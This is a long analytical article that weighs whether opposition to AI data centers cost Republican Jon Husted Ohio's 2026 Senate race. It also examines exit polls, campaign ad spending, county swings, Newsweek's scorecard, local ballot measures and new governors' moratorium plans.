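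AdImpact counted $311 million of advertising that mentioned AI data centers in 137 races across the country, and Democrats paid for $234 million of it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Strategists probably wouldn't have spent that much on a message they thought was useless, but they could all have been wrong.

Christian Britschgi made the broadest version of the case in Reason, a libertarian magazine that is favorable to data centers. In *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026), he argued that voters who worry about data centers mostly worry about electricity prices, so their anger at data centers adds to their anger about the cost of living. On this view, a pollster who lists "data centers" and "prices" as separate issues will undercount the first. Britschgi conceded that it would be "silly" to credit the Democrats' large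 victories to a single issue.

He also reported evidence against his own case. Shortly before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. This conflicts with the NRSC's account of its private polling in August. Neither the operatives nor the committee published enough detail for outsiders to decide between them. The attack may also have weakened between August and November as voters got used to it and Republicans changed their positions.

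The other piece of evidence is an analysis Dave Vorland posted on social media, which found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi's explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try a new message. A comparison between races can't separate the effect of a weak message from that of a difficult district, and it would be just as unreliable if the Democrats who ran such ads had done better.

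### What voters told pollsters on Election Day

In exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed having a data center built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opposition was 76% nationally, and 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans, according to Lundry. NBC's exit poll also found 76%, but the two results may not be independent, because television networks have traditionally shared exit poll interviews. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found about three-quarters opposed.

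Pollsters got very different answers when they asked how much the issue mattered.

| Survey | What the pollster asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Importance of AI and data centers to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| CBS exit poll | Importance of AI data centers to the vote | A major factor for over half |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centers to the vote | About 25% crucial |
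| TrueDot, for OpenAI | The most important issue in the vote | 3% named data centers |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |

These results are compatible, because a voter can call five issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Questions that allow many answers make every issue look influential. In NBC's exit poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living, followed by the Iran war at 74% and immigration enforcement at 73%. Data centers were well behind at 56%. Questions that allow one answer can understate an issue that is second on a voter's list but still settles a close decision. In TrueDot's survey, data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues. TrueDot's wording experiment is a reason to be cautious about the higher figures.

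None of these importance figures is for Ohio alone, but the national ones allow a rough estimate. If 23% of Ohio voters also considered data centers crucial, about one in nine of them would have had to switch from Husted to Brown over the issue to change the result. If the only voters who switched were those who named it as their top issue, and they were 3% of voters in Ohio as they were nationally, nearly all of them would have had to switch.

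Opposition to data centers affects an election only when it changes votes. For that to happen, a voter must care enough about the issue to act on it, believe that the candidates differ on it, and otherwise have been willing to vote for the other candidate. A Toledo Democrat who told an exit pollster that data centers were crucial was probably voting for Brown anyway. A farmer who didn't want a data center in his township might still have voted for Husted because of abortion, guns or party loyalty.

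CBS found many voters like that farmer. Most people who opposed data centers backed Democrats, which CBS described as a benefit to the party. But most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Opponents could therefore have favored Democrats mainly because Democrats dislike data centers more, even if the issue changed few votes.

The most favorable finding for Democrats comes from a Hart Research survey for Climate Power, the group that had advised the party to campaign on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS, which relied on Climate Power's account, reports that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, after giving neither party an edge in August. Asked whether Trump and his party cared more about data centers than about ordinary Americans, 56% agreed and 20% did not. Climate Power has an interest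 in showing that its advice worked, and it used the poll to urge the new Congress to adopt its policies. Even at face value, the result doesn't show that data centers changed votes, because people who have settled on a party for other reasons often come to prefer it on new issues as well.

### Trump, prices and Brown's own standing

The main rival explanation is that Ohioans were voting against President Trump. David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor was that "Trump's popularity has plummeted." He thought Trump had "given away the Republican advantage" in the state.

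Polls support him. The Highland County Press' *Poll shows Ohio voters are mad at Trump* reported an October survey in which 57% of Ohioans disapproved of Trump's performance. In CNN's exit poll, 57% of voters disapproved and 41% approved. Brown won 85% of those who disapproved, and Husted won 93% of those who approved. Nearly all of Brown's votes therefore came from voters who disapproved of Trump.

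In late September, Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, September 2026* (2026) asked 1,298 registered voters about their vote for Congress, and 41% called it mainly a vote against Trump, while 25% called it a vote for him. This question has the same weakness as asking people whether data centers influenced them, but far more people cited Trump in this poll than cited data centers in TrueDot's.

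Prices were the other large grievance. Just before the election, 49% of Ohio's likely voters called the economy poor and 23% called it only fair, according to *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,090 people. Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026), which combined its polls of Ohio, Alaska, Iowa and Texas, found that inflation and the cost of living were voters' top priority, with government corruption one point behind. Asked what besides the parties was to blame for the economy, voters most often picked corporate greed, the Iran war and tariffs.

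Electric bills are part of the cost of living, so this explanation overlaps with Britschgi's. Lundry, who thinks data centers were a real issue but not the main one, called them the part of the "affordability election" that voters could see. The two writers disagree less than their headlines suggest, but they leave open what would have happened if Brown had never mentioned data centers. Voters angry about groceries, gasoline and power bills would still have had plenty of reasons to reject the president's party.

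Brown also attacked Husted over the House Bill 6 bribery scandal. Smedley and Tang found that corruption tied with costs as Ohioans' top priority in August. If Husted lost some votes that another Republican would have kept, House Bill 6 could explain the loss as well as data centers could.

Brown also had unusual strengths as a candidate. He had won three Senate elections in Ohio, while Husted had reached the Senate by appointment. Jessica Taylor of the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, thought Brown "functions more as the incumbent in this race," according to Ballotpedia's *Appointed senator and former senator face off* (2026). In Bowling Green State University's September poll, a quarter of likely voters mistakenly believed he was the incumbent. Brown's campaign had raised $68 million by mid-October, more than three times as much as Husted's.

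Much of the change since 2024 came from Republicans who did not vote. Turnout always falls between a presidential election and a midterm, but Husted received about 753,000 fewer votes than Bernie Moreno had in 2024, while Brown received about 297,000 fewer than when he lost to Moreno. In CNN's exit poll, 49% of Ohio voters said they had voted for Trump in 2024 and 43% for Kamala Harris, a gap of 6 points, although Trump had carried the state by 11. If people remembered their votes accurately, the change in who turned out could account for roughly half of the 9-point swing from Moreno's victory to Husted's defeat.

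About 10% of those Trump voters, or nearly 5% of the electorate, chose Brown. If data centers decided the race entirely by converting Trump voters, they must have converted more than half of the ones who chose Brown. That seems high, because Brown had always appealed to some Trump voters. In 2024, before he began attacking data centers, he lost by 3.6 points while Harris lost by 11.2.

### How other Republicans did

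Husted shared the ballot with Republicans who had no record of promoting data centers, so their results show roughly how he might have done without such a record. Except for the Senate margin, the figures below come from nearly complete counts and may differ slightly from the certified results.

| Ohio race | Democratic margin |
|---|---|
| Governor | +8.3 |
| US Senate | +5.3 |
| Secretary of state | +3.5 |
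| US House, all 15 districts combined | +3.4 |
| Ohio Supreme Court, Brunner's seat | +2.7 |
| Ohio Supreme Court, Hawkins' seat | +2.0 |
| Treasurer | +1.1 |
| Attorney general | +0.6 |
| Auditor | −1.6 |

A supporter of the memo could point out that Republicans did worst in the two races at the top of the table, where data centers were most prominent. Vivek Ramaswamy, who had praised the data center boom in 2025, lost the governor's race to Amy Acton by about eight points. Kasler (2026), in *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results*, noted that Trump had won the state by 11.

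But voters also knew the most about the candidates in these races. In a contest for treasurer, many people have little to go on except the party label, so the result tends to be close to the state's usual partisan balance. Ramaswamy, Husted, Acton and Brown were famous enough that voters could personally dislike the two Republicans and be won over by the two Democrats.

The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that data centers cost Husted the seat. Democrats won the six lower statewide races by an average of 1.4 points, and Husted did about 4 points worse than the average Republican in those races. Even if data centers caused that whole difference, and Brown's popularity, his money and House Bill 6 caused none of it, Husted would still have lost by about a point without the issue. He did only 2 points worse than the Republican House candidates.

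Brown had outperformed his party by more in 2018, when he won by 6.8 points and the Democratic candidate for governor lost by 3.7. If Husted's record on data centers had given Brown a large extra advantage in 2026, Brown should have run further ahead of other Democrats than usual. Instead he ran behind Acton and only modestly ahead of the others. The comparison isn't exact, since the other candidates change from one election to the next, but it suggests that the issue had no large effect specific to Husted.

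The claim could still be true in either of two cases. Without the attacks over data centers, Husted might have been a much stronger candidate than the average Republican. He had won statewide elections before, and a few polls in early 2026 had him narrowly ahead. Or data centers might have hurt every Republican in Ohio, including candidates for treasurer, because voters blamed the party for the president's support of data centers. A comparison among Ohio Republicans would not show damage they all shared.

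Democrats flipped eight Senate seats in states that Trump had carried in 2024. Zuckerman and Tobias reported that Democrats had already won Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina by the time the Associated Press called Ohio. South Carolina is considerably more Republican than Ohio, so a swing large enough to defeat Husted could evidently happen to a candidate without his record.

These states aren't a clean comparison because data centers were an issue in some of them too. Democrats in South Carolina and Texas campaigned on the subject. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes similar platforms among the Democrats who won governorships in Texas and Georgia. A better comparison would be a Senate race in a similar state where neither side advertised about data centers, but there may not be many, since $311 million of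 such ads ran across 42 states.

The change in party preference also looks large enough to explain the result without a cause specific to Ohio. Marist found in September that Ohioans preferred a Democratic candidate for Congress to a Republican one by 3 points. In October 2024, a majority had preferred the Republican, and only 46% the Democrat. Preferences on this question, which names no candidate, therefore swung by at least 7 points, compared with 9 points between Brown's two Senate races.

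### Counties with large projects

Brown won seven counties that he had lost in 2024, and two of them have data center projects that drew attention. In Wood County, in northwestern Ohio, Meta has a large project outside Bowling Green that Brown featured in an ad. In Delaware County, north of Columbus, a 480,000-square-foot AI data center was under construction in Lewis Center. No Democrat had carried Delaware County in a Senate race since 1986.

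Moreno had won both Delaware and Wood counties narrowly in 2024, so their change of sides is not proof that voters near data centers turned on Husted. Akashic's *Ohio 2024 Senate Election*, a table of county results, puts Moreno's margin at 1.5 points in Delaware and 2.3 in Wood. In the other five counties that changed sides, Mahoning, Erie, Lake, Trumbull and Portage, it ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 points. The next closest county was Stark, at 13.2.

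If every county in Ohio had moved toward Brown by the statewide 9 points, exactly these seven would have flipped. The flips are therefore no evidence of a special reaction near data centers. They don't rule one out either, because a county can swing by 15 points without flipping. A proper test would compare the swing near large projects with the swing in places that had similar voters and no project.

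Even that test would measure only part of the issue. People near a building site object to the noise and to the land and water it uses, while higher capacity charges affect households all over Ohio. If Brown's ads persuaded people mainly because of their electric bills, Husted could have lost votes in a county with no data center.

### Newsweek's scorecard

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) appeared to provide national evidence for the memo's view. The magazine had scored every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1, an "AI Skeptic," to 5, an "AI Booster." It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that lawmakers with the most favorable records on AI were the most likely to lose.

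Newsweek's House percentage is correct, but its Senate percentage is not. The magazine wrote that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40%. It may have reached 60% by counting a third senator, Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom it described as the largest recipient of donations from AI boosters, but receiving industry donations is not the same as having a booster score.

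Newsweek's share for senators may also be too high. The two boosters it named as losing Senate races were Husted and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, but Hinson was a House member running for the Senate, not an incumbent senator. If she was one of the magazine's two, only one of the five defeated senators, Husted, had a booster score, and the share falls to 20%.

The larger flaw applies to the House figure as well. To know whether boosters were more likely to lose, readers need to know how common boosters were among the Republicans who won, and Newsweek did not report that. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran for reelection and 15 lost, 13 of them boosters. That gives the headline figure of 87%, however many of the 200 were boosters. If 174 were, 7.5% of boosters lost, compared with 7.7% of the others, and a pro-AI record would have made no difference. If only 100 were, 13% of boosters lost, compared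 with 2% of the others, and the record would look harmful to candidates.

Judging by Newsweek's other numbers, favorable records on data centers were common. The magazine gave Republicans in Congress an average score of 3.64, which it labeled "Lean Booster," and Democrats an average of 1.97. In a year when voters were removing Republicans, most of the losers would have scored higher than most Democrats even if data centers had no effect on their races.

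Even a complete count would need to compare boosters with other Republicans in equally competitive seats, because House incumbents who lose usually represent competitive districts. The overall score also covers AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so a member could earn a high score without promoting any data centers. Gabe Evans of Colorado is on the list of defeated boosters, although he had sponsored the House version of Husted's bill to make data centers pay for their power.

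Ohio's House results offer little evidence that support for data centers led to Republican defeats. Of the three Ohio House Republicans who lost, only Mike Carey is on Newsweek's list of defeated data center boosters. Max Miller and Mike Turner are not.

### Evidence that would isolate the effect

An experiment could test how much Brown's data center ads were able to change votes. Researchers would randomly assign some Ohio voters to watch one of those ads, others to watch his attack over House Bill 6 or prices, and the rest to watch something unrelated, then ask everyone whom they would vote for in the Senate race. Brown would have run other ads if he had not run these, so the damage to Husted from the data center issue is only the amount beyond what the next best attack would have done. The experiment would not capture the effects of months of repetition or of Husted's replies.

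Interviews with the same people in June and November would help show whether data centers changed the result. If they did, many voters who supported Husted in June and disliked data centers should have left him by November, and at a higher rate than similar voters who felt the same way about Trump and prices but didn't mind data centers. A poll taken only on Election Day can't show this, because it doesn't record what voters thought in June.

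Precinct results could provide another check. In Ashville, around Bowling Green and near the Columbus projects, analysts could compare Husted's vote with that of Frank LaRose, the only Republican on the same ballot to win a statewide executive office. If Husted trailed LaRose by much more there than in similar places elsewhere, his record on data centers would be a likely reason. Analysts could also compare television markets where Brown's data center ads ran more or less often, as long as they accounted for his other ads there.

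The NRSC has some of the missing evidence. It could publish the wording, sample and results of the August poll behind its memo, including how far support for Husted fell after voters heard about data centers and after they heard each of the other attacks.

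## Did politicians turn away from data centers, as the memo warned?

The NRSC's last claim was that if Husted lost "and data centers get the blame," politicians across the country would take notice, "and they will not go near the next one," according to a passage Axios published. Husted lost, and some commentators blamed data centers. But by then governors and candidates in both parties had been backing away from the industry for months. To confirm the forecast, someone would have to find officials who still supported data centers on Election Day and stopped because of Husted's loss.

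### Who had moved before the leak

The change started at least a year before the vote. After the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, Fortune (2025) reported that AI data centers were "quietly reshaping local and state politics." The Vindicator's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026) reported that at least ten communities in Ohio's Mahoning Valley had declared moratoriums by early August 2026. State politicians also shifted that summer, most of them before the memo leaked on August 19.

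| Date in 2026 | Politician | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Jim Runestad, chair of the Michigan Republican Party | Proposed a one-year halt to data center projects |
| June 10 | Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | Told regulators to protect households from data centers' costs |
| July 27 | Amy Acton, Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio | Called for a conditional moratorium |
| August 3 | Abbott | Ordered an audit before any project could move forward |
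| August 6 | Vivek Ramaswamy, Republican candidate for governor of Ohio | Promised to halt approvals until companies met three conditions |
| August 18 | Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | Tied state permits to local approval |
| August 19 | Tom Barrett, Republican congressman from Michigan | Began airing an ad about opposing tax money for data centers |
| August 20 | Mike Rogers, Republican candidate for senator from Michigan | Called for a one-year moratorium |
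| September 21 | Abbott | Stopped new state environmental permits |

Shapiro had said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in Pennsylvania. Under his executive order, developers can sign a binding agreement to pay for their own power supply, consult residents early, hire locally and conserve water (Office of the Pennsylvania Governor, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order*, 2026). The state then reviews their applications as they arrive, but it issues no permit until local governments have approved the project. Developers who won't sign must get every local approval before the state starts its review, and they lose the sales-tax exemption on their equipment. Aton and Marshall noted in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (2026) that the order stops short of a moratorium but effectively halts projects that local officials oppose.

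Shapiro signed his order the day before the leak, so the leak can't have prompted it. His reelection campaign is a more likely reason. Axios reported that his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, had accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. He soon ran an ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Abbott turned away from data centers in stages. In November 2025 he welcomed a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development." Seven months later, according to Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), he told regulators to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need. His August audit covered every data center waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive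 Data Center Audit* (2026) put the waiting requests at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centers made up roughly 90% of the new requests. Nobody expects developers to build all of that, so a governor would have had reason to weed out speculative projects even if voters had supported data centers. In September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data center projects until they had completed audits of their power and water use.

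Rogers is the politician the memo most likely influenced. In July he said communities that want data centers should be able to have them, under rules to protect the grid and the environment. One day after the leak, he called for a moratorium. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) described the change as a "massive shift." But his state party's chair had proposed the policy 11 weeks earlier, according to *Runestad proposes one-year moratorium on data centers, urging caution and scrutiny* (News From The States, 2026). The memo may therefore have affected the timing of Rogers's decision more than the decision itself.

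Newsweek treated Rogers and Barrett as part of a burst of Republican messaging that followed the memo. Barrett's ad fits that description less well, because it began airing on the day of the leak, and a campaign normally needs more than a few hours to write, film and place an ad. In the ad, Barrett said he had "stood up to my own party" by voting against giving tax dollars to data centers. His Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, was already attacking him on the issue, which gave him a more immediate reason to run it.

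By August 20, Representative Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, was running ads against "Data Center David Crowley," his Democratic opponent, and calling for an end to tax incentives for data centers. A few months earlier, Tiffany had called data centers "exciting new technology." Neither candidate proposed a moratorium.

In Ohio, both candidates for governor had taken positions before the memo existed. Ingles (2026) reported Acton's plan on July 27 in *Ohio governor candidate Amy Acton urges conditional moratorium on new data centers*. Ramaswamy answered ten days later. His terms on electricity, which included the free electricity he promised host communities, were stricter than Acton's. He also wanted data centers to pay their full property taxes and meet strict air and water standards. If a company failed any of these conditions, he said, "the data center won't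 be built. Period."

Abbott and Ramaswamy both lost in November to Democrats who wanted moratoriums. President Trump's unpopularity hurt Republicans everywhere, so their defeats don't prove that voters rejected them for changing position late. But the races give other politicians little reason to think that changing position the summer before an election is enough to protect them.

### How candidates who wanted a moratorium did

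Primary elections had also given politicians mixed evidence before the memo leaked. Francesca Hong, the only candidate for governor of Wisconsin who supported a moratorium, lost the Democratic primary to Crowley on August 11 by less than a percentage point. The Intercept's *Francesca Hong's Loss in Wisconsin is a Win for AI Data Centers* (2026) called the result a loss for the moratorium movement, but reported that an argument over her old tweets about Thanksgiving had dominated the final days of the campaign. Because the race was so close and the tweets drew so much attention, it is hard to tell whether the moratorium helped or hurt her.

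Lawrence had won his primary in Michigan a week earlier. In his victory speech, he said that a candidate who takes no money from Silicon Valley "can fight hard for a federal moratorium on data centers." In Colorado, Melat Kiros campaigned for a moratorium and unseated Diana DeGette, a Democrat who had served 15 terms in the House. Cindy Holscher won the Democratic nomination for governor of Kansas after calling for a moratorium, although as a state senator she had voted for a bill that would have expanded data centers.

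Results were also mixed for Republican primary candidates who opposed data centers. Chuck Gray won in Wyoming after promising to stop them, while Nancy Mace lost her primary for governor of South Carolina after calling for a state moratorium.

Reporters described the position of Abdul El-Sayed, Rogers's opponent, differently. Axios reported that he had called for state and federal moratoriums, but Cama wrote that he had not called for a large-scale one. At a rally beside a data center campus in Saline Township, El-Sayed said officials could not approve any more "until we have federal-level guardrails." That is close to a conditional moratorium, one of several policies the word can describe.

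### What the campaigns spent

Advertising about data centers also grew sharply before anyone knew Ohio's result. An NPR analysis of AdImpact's data, published by MPR News, found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August on ads mentioning data centers. Ads rarely mentioned them in January, but monthly mentions reached 62 by June, more than 110 in July and roughly 164 in August.

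Most of the money went to races for offices with real influence over data centers. Candidates for governor and their supporters accounted for about $32 million, compared with $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that governors were under heavy pressure to slow construction. Governors therefore had reasons to turn against data centers regardless of the outcome of the Ohio Senate race.

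Just over $22 million of the spending on data center ads supported Republicans and just over $21 million supported Democrats, though Democrats ran 127 different ads and Republicans 67. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising came from a fight within the party. Six of the nine data center ads in Georgia's race for governor attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost a June runoff to another Republican, Rick Jackson. Outside Georgia, Democrats outspent Republicans by roughly two to one.

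The gap widened in the fall. AdImpact counted $311 million in spending over the whole campaign, $234 million of it by Democrats. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, campaigns spent almost six times as much in the last two months as in the first eight, and Democrats accounted for about four-fifths of the later spending. The leak may have encouraged them, because Democratic strategists learned from it that the Republicans' own polling showed the attack was effective. But campaigns spend most of their money in the fall anyway.

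### The 47 local measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46. These figures come from Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which put the median vote for restriction at about 77%. Early articles reported 40 wins out of 41, including Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), which used Ballotpedia's figures. The totals probably differ because Lundry and Ballotpedia defined data center measures differently. Lundry's tracker includes requirements for public votes that were "written to stop a data center," even if the ballot question doesn't use those words.

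How strongly people voted for restriction depended on what the ballot asked.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
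| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%. It requires a large data center that wants a tax break to post a bond first.

Across all types, the restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. Lundry argues that voters say no to a data center they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. Grove City, Ohio, approved a requirement for public votes on big developments with only 55%. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with 53%, though residents needed it to get any say over a data center at an old power plant. These measures would also have affected other kinds of development, so some people may have voted against them for reasons unrelated to data centers.

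The wording of the ballot measures can't explain the overall result, because voters evidently understood which side they were voting for. In the 13 measures where "yes" meant allowing a data center, "no" won every time. In all but one of the others, voters chose "yes" to restrict data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

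Still, the 47 measures are a poor sample of the country. They drew about 260,000 votes, and many reached the ballot because a project had already angered residents. A town where most people welcomed a data center would have had little reason to hold a vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, where the council had rezoned about 546 acres, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and submitted 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning anyway. In Ashville, where residents had gone to the Ohio Supreme Court to get a referendum, a similar majority rejected the village's agreement with EdgeConneX.

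Many of the bans target only large facilities. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would rule out a center like the one Meta plans in Piqua, Ohio, which could use 1,400 megawatts.

Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the Meta project. The recall is a much clearer warning to council members elsewhere than Husted's defeat, because Ohioans had many other reasons to vote against Husted, including prices and Trump. Local politicians who avoid the next project could be reacting to Piqua rather than to the Senate race.

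Voters had also warned politicians before November. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require public approval before the city creates large tax districts to finance development.

### What the new governors plan to do

Democrats took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised moratoriums, according to Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026). The Associated Press expects tougher regulation to follow.

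Texas matters most to the industry, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, called for a moratorium in July. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that the moratorium would stop new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She wants companies to hire union labor and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She would also end subsidies and make water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply. The legislative session that could pass these laws ends in mid-2027, so the halt could last for months, or much longer if legislators refuse. Abbott had already stopped permits, but companies could get them again by completing the state's audits, without waiting for new laws.

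Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has started with taxes. *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms' first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reported that she is seeking new limits on the industry's tax breaks, but that her promised construction moratorium faces legal and political questions. Her plan includes an executive order to pause incentives and an attempt to repeal the sales-tax exemption, according to Focal News' *Bottoms Pledges Data Center Crackdown as First Major Test* (2026), but she did not address the pause on construction permits. DeWine's pause in Ohio showed that a politician can pause incentives without opposing construction.

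No single office in Ohio approves or rejects data centers, so Acton's moratorium would have to work through decisions that state officials control, such as environmental permits and utility rules, or through a new law. The data center bills that stalled in the legislature in June will lapse if they don't pass by the end of the year. Opponents have also tried to bypass the legislature. In March, Ohio's attorney general let a group start collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 for a 2026 vote. Conserve Ohio is now aiming for a 2027 vote on its proposed moratorium.

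Congress could act too, but Husted's bill to make data centers pay for their power will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then have the power to hold hearings and demand documents. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas." Trump can still veto any restrictions that Congress passes.

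These plans give the committee's forecast little support. Hinojosa and Acton had called for moratoriums in July. Bottoms was already campaigning on the issue by June 4, when the sitting governor attacked her position (Hallas 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). The elections gave all three the power to keep promises they had already made, and they would have had it even if Husted had won.

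### Projects and share prices

The clearest cancellations so far are the local ones in Wilmington and Ashville. In Texas, very large sites are under construction, including the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which would mostly serve Anthropic. Hinojosa has said her moratorium would apply to new permits, so a site that already has all its permits should be able to continue, but one that still needs a permit for its next phase might not.

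Banks quickly tried to estimate how much construction was at risk. Goldman Sachs said that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity, Stanciuc reported. Most of those projects could still go ahead if the states impose conditions instead of bans. Morgan Stanley named the developers MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital, SEI and Galaxy Digital as the most exposed in Texas, along with power companies such as Vistra and NRG. The investment firm Baird warned that a moratorium could also hurt Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power.

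Two days after the election, technology stocks had their worst day in a year. Reuters reported that investors were worried about whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction, but also about financing and the returns on AI spending. The election can explain only part of the decline, because 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks had already fallen by more than 10% in October. *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026) also treated Wall Street's cooler view of the industry and the election of more skeptics as separate threats to construction in Georgia. If developers cancel projects in 2027, it may be hard to tell whether they did so because they lost a permit or because they lost financing.

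Political spending hadn't protected the industry's allies. Elon Musk, whose AI company was exploring new sites in Texas, spent at least $474 million supporting Republicans in the midterms. Of that, $224 million went to Texas, where Abbott still lost. This didn't test the NRSC's advice, because Musk was backing a party rather than explaining data centers.

### Officials and towns that still want data centers

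Most of the politicians who changed position in the summer asked for conditions on data centers, although the committee had predicted that politicians would "not go near the next one." Shapiro's order lets construction continue, and Pennsylvania construction unions praised it because it gives "responsible" developers a way to build. The order applies only to new applications, and five of the 58 projects that had approached the state's environmental agency already had every permit they needed for their first phase.

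NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution* found that most elected Republicans were still promoting data center construction, and that the ones embracing limits were those in difficult races. House Speaker Mike Johnson, campaigning with Barrett in August, called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect." Trump left candidates free to disagree, saying "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*.

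Some candidates tried to support both the industry and the people who live near its data centers. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, promoted AI as important to American competitiveness but told an audience in Naples that he didn't want a data center near their homes or his own. A politician with that position may accept a data center in a remote industrial area but oppose one almost anywhere voters live.

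Some communities find the tax revenue from data centers hard to refuse. In Quincy, Washington, data centers account for more than half of the local property-tax base, Axios reported. An investor defending the industry cited the town as proof that data centers can rescue struggling places. Towns that already have data centers, like Quincy, may also keep supporting them because losing the industry would take away much of their tax revenue.

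Governor Brian Kemp of Georgia, a Republican, made a similar case in June, saying poor areas of his state were begging for data centers to bring jobs. In August, he was still defending the industry's tax breaks while governors from Texas to Pennsylvania were imposing limits, according to *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (Bluestein, 2026). Bottoms succeeds him in January.
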